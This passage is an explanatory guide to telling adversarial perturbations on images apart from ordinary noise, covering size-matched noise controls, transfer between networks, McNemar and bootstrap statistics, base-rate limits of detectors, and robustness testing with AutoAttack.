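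Without the original picture, an investigator can make an approximate pair by removing noise from the suspect picture with ordinary software and adding fresh Gaussian noise at the estimated strength. The investigator then compares the network's answers on the two noisy pictures. If the fresh noise does much less harm, the original perturbation probably wasn't plain noise. This comparison is weaker than one with a true original because noise removal also blurs fine detail and may leave part of the perturbation behind. The method needs calibrating on clean pictures with known Gaussian noise added, where it should show no difference if it works.

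The investigator can also add increasing amounts of noise to the suspect picture. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that this often restores the right answer after a weak attack, but that too much noise leads to some other class. Ordinary noisy pictures near the boundary may also change back, so the investigator should run the same check on noisy pictures that the network got wrong.

### Choosing models when the target is unknown

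A perturbation made for one network may do little to another. If the investigator doesn't know which model an attacker had in mind, testing only one could easily miss an attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how well their universal perturbations carried over between six ImageNet networks:

| Network the perturbation was made for | Images fooled on that network | Images fooled on the other five |
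|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

Universal perturbations made for either VGG-16 or VGG-19, which have nearly the same design, fooled the other network about 73% of the time. Testing two similar networks therefore adds little to testing one, and Balaban's ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are also closely related. A better selection today would include a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a model like CLIP, preferably trained on different data. Universal perturbations also transfer unusually well between networks, but Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations seldom fooled a network trained on different images.

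Networks also differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate, so low accuracy on the suspect images may only show that a network is fragile. The investigator should compare each network's accuracy on those images with its accuracy under noise of the same size. An attack is more likely if a network loses 5 percentage points to noise and 45 to the suspect perturbation than if it loses 40 to noise and 45 to the perturbation.

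Different networks can give different wrong labels for the same photograph when attacked. Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran 16 attacks on 1,000 photographs for each of four networks. They found that the wrong label depended more on the network than on the attack. In 52.2% of cases, it was the class that had ranked second on the clean photograph. A photograph of jeans was labeled a miniskirt in 63 out of 64 cases, but the wrong labels for most photographs varied more. They did not test random noise, which may well tend to produce the second-ranked class too, so an error of this kind isn't evidence of an attack.

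### What to record

For every network and every set of images, the investigator should record:

- accuracy, and which class the network chose for each image;
- the average top probability, on all images and on mistakes alone;
- the gap between the top two logits, which still varies after the top probability has reached 1.0;
- the share of all images that the network gets wrong with a top probability above a fixed threshold, such as 0.9;
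- calibration on separate clean images, with a reliability diagram as well as the expected calibration error.

If the investigator fits a temperature on those separate clean images, the same temperature must apply to every set.

The investigator also has to choose the networks, the main confidence measure and the threshold before looking at the results. Five networks and four measures give 20 comparisons, one of which may show the signature by chance.

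The same advance plan should name the results that would count against the hypothesis. Balaban's proposal fails for a given network if size-matched noise lowers accuracy about as much as the suspect perturbation does, or if damage-matched noise produces about as many confident mistakes. The plan should define "about as much" with a number, for example a difference of less than 10 percentage points with a confidence interval that excludes anything larger. A difference may miss statistical significance only because there were too few images. If the suspect images cause many mistakes but few confident ones, that counts against the signature but doesn't rule out an attack.

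### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An investigator has 100 originals and their suspect versions, and gives a network each suspect image and a copy of its original with one draw of size-matched Gaussian noise:

| | Right on the suspect image | Wrong on the suspect image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the noisy copy | 43 | 48 |
| Wrong on the noisy copy | 3 | 6 |

Accuracy is 91% with noise and 46% with the suspect perturbation. McNemar's test, which *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, describes as suited to comparing two classifiers on the same data, works equally well for one classifier under two conditions. It ignores the 49 images with the same result in both conditions. If the two perturbations were equally harmful, each of the other 51 images would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The exact test gives the chance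 of a split at least as uneven as 48 to 3:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{51}{i}\Big(\frac12\Big)^{51} = \frac{2 \times 22{,}152}{2^{51}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-11}$$

This is about 2 in 100 billion. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-*p* version of the test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. In their calculations, the exact test was too cautious. Its false positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, although up to 5% was allowed. The mid-*p* test's rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios. In this example the mid-*p* test gives about 1 in 100 billion, so the choice makes no practical difference, but it can matter when the split is closer.

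The tiny *p*-value shows only that the suspect perturbation harms classification more than Gaussian noise of the same size. Blurring the image could also produce a tiny *p*-value, and the test doesn't account for the classifier's confidence.

To compare confidence, the investigator strengthens the noise until accuracy with noise is also 46%. Suppose the network now makes a mistake with over 90% confidence on 38 suspect images and 9 noisy ones, and that 7 of the originals led to such mistakes in both versions. That leaves 31 originals with a confident mistake only in the suspect version and 2 with one only in the noisy version, for which the exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of about 1 in 8 million. This is the most direct test of the signature because it measures errors and confidence together and includes all 100 images.

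To estimate the difference in confidence, the investigator can take the images that the network misclassified in both the suspect and noisy versions, and compare the average top probability for each version. If there are 33 such images, and the averages are 0.88 for the suspect versions and 0.62 for the noisy ones, the difference is 0.26. Using the same images for both averages prevents the difference from arising because one perturbation causes errors on harder images than the other.

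A bootstrap gives an interval for this difference. The computer draws 100 images at random from the 100 originals, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the difference from the drawn images that were misclassified both ways, and repeats this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the 33 individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.36.

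Twenty noisy copies of one original aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on matching pictures with text, describes resampling the source images and including all the altered versions of each one drawn. The same applies when several networks classify each picture, since three networks and 100 pictures don't give 300 independent tests.

*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) reports that the BCa bootstrap interval, which corrects for bias and for a lopsided distribution, contained the true average more reliably than this simple percentile interval at every sample size tried. Most statistical software includes BCa.

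The bootstrap is less suitable for counts when the classifier's correctness changes between conditions on only a few images. Suppose it classifies 4 images out of 100 correctly under noise but incorrectly under the suspect perturbation, and the other 96 don't change. A resample misses all 4 with a probability of $0.96^{100}$, or 1.7%, so the bootstrap gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.03. The exact McNemar test gives 0.125, the probability that all 4 changes go in the same direction if each direction is equally likely. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle email, gives this reason for preferring the exact test when few pairs disagree.

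### Reading the four possible results

In the table below, accuracy is compared with size-matched noise, and confidence is the average top probability on mistakes, compared with damage-matched noise:

| Accuracy on the suspect images | Confidence in mistakes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Higher | A strong attack on this network or a similar one; a fixed pattern or other distortion that looks like another class; harder scenes, if the images aren't paired |
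| Much lower | Similar or lower | An attack that stops near the boundary; an attack that carries over weakly from another model; a network trained to resist attacks; blur or another ordinary distortion |
| Similar | Higher | Too few mistakes for a reliable average; a distortion such as increased contrast that raises confidence generally |
| Similar | Similar or lower | Ordinary noise; an attack on a very different model; an attack that resizing or compression has disabled |

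The first row is the confidence signature. The flipped and blurred sets help narrow down the possible explanations for it, but no set of controls can include every ordinary distortion. The evidence for an attack becomes much stronger if the investigator can also attack clean originals with a known method and get similar perturbations, wrong labels and confidence levels.

The second row is the easiest to misread because it includes both attacks with the smallest possible perturbation and heavy blur. Perturbation size helps to tell them apart, since minimal attacks are usually tiny and most ordinary distortions that do as much damage are larger.

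### Why a result for a set doesn't settle a single image

The invented result is very strong evidence about the set of 100 pictures, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. The network made a confident mistake on 38 suspect images and on 9 images with damage-matched noise. If a picture was equally likely to come from either group and the network made a confident mistake on it, there would still be a 19% chance that it had only noise. A set can also contain both attacked and unattacked pictures, as Hossen and colleagues suspected of reCAPTCHA's, and a strong overall result doesn't show which ones somebody attacked.

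The problem is much worse when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 images:

| | Adversarial | Not adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged images, about 2%, are adversarial. For half of the flagged images to be adversarial, the detector would have to keep catching 95% of the attacks while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary images.

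If two detectors have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, the chance that an image is adversarial rises from 2% when one flags it to about 27% when both do. Their mistakes often won't be independent, because both may misclassify the same unusual photograph. A company that screens uploads can still use such a detector to choose images for closer inspection, but a flag alone doesn't justify accusing someone of an attack.

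### Measuring a model's robustness

A robustness test measures how easily a model can be fooled, whereas the confidence test is used to identify perturbations of unknown origin. The robustness test involves setting a limit on the perturbation and searching for any permitted change that causes the model to make an error. The result is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack.

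This figure can only be too high, never too low, because a stronger attack might succeed where the others failed. Weak attacks therefore make a model look safer than it is. The usual starting point is AutoAttack, the combination that Croce and Hein published in 2020, which runs four attacks without manual tuning:

1. projected gradient descent with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss;
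2. the same method with a loss based on the gaps between logits;
3. an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation;
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The second attack deals with saturation, which can leave cross-entropy with no gradient to follow. The basic form of its loss is

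$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of (5, 3, 1) with class 1 correct, this is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so a model can't escape the attack just by having large logits.

The four attacks cover different weaknesses, and the last, which makes random changes, also serves as a check on the others. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attacks fail, the gradients are probably misleading. A simpler check is to compare each attack with noise of the same size, because an attack that does no better than noise isn't working. Accuracy should also fall to nearly zero once the limit on the size of the change is large enough to turn any picture plain grey.

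AutoAttack was still a common benchmark for ordinary classifiers in 2025 and 2026. The PRBench comparison of 229 networks reported accuracy under both AutoAttack and random noise, which makes it easy to see when a training method improves only one of them. A model that adds randomness, cleans its input or rejects suspicious images also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack that targets the whole system, because AutoAttack's standard version is a fixed set of attacks that wasn't designed for those steps. Evaluations of recent detectors, such as AEGIS, don't always include an adaptive attack.
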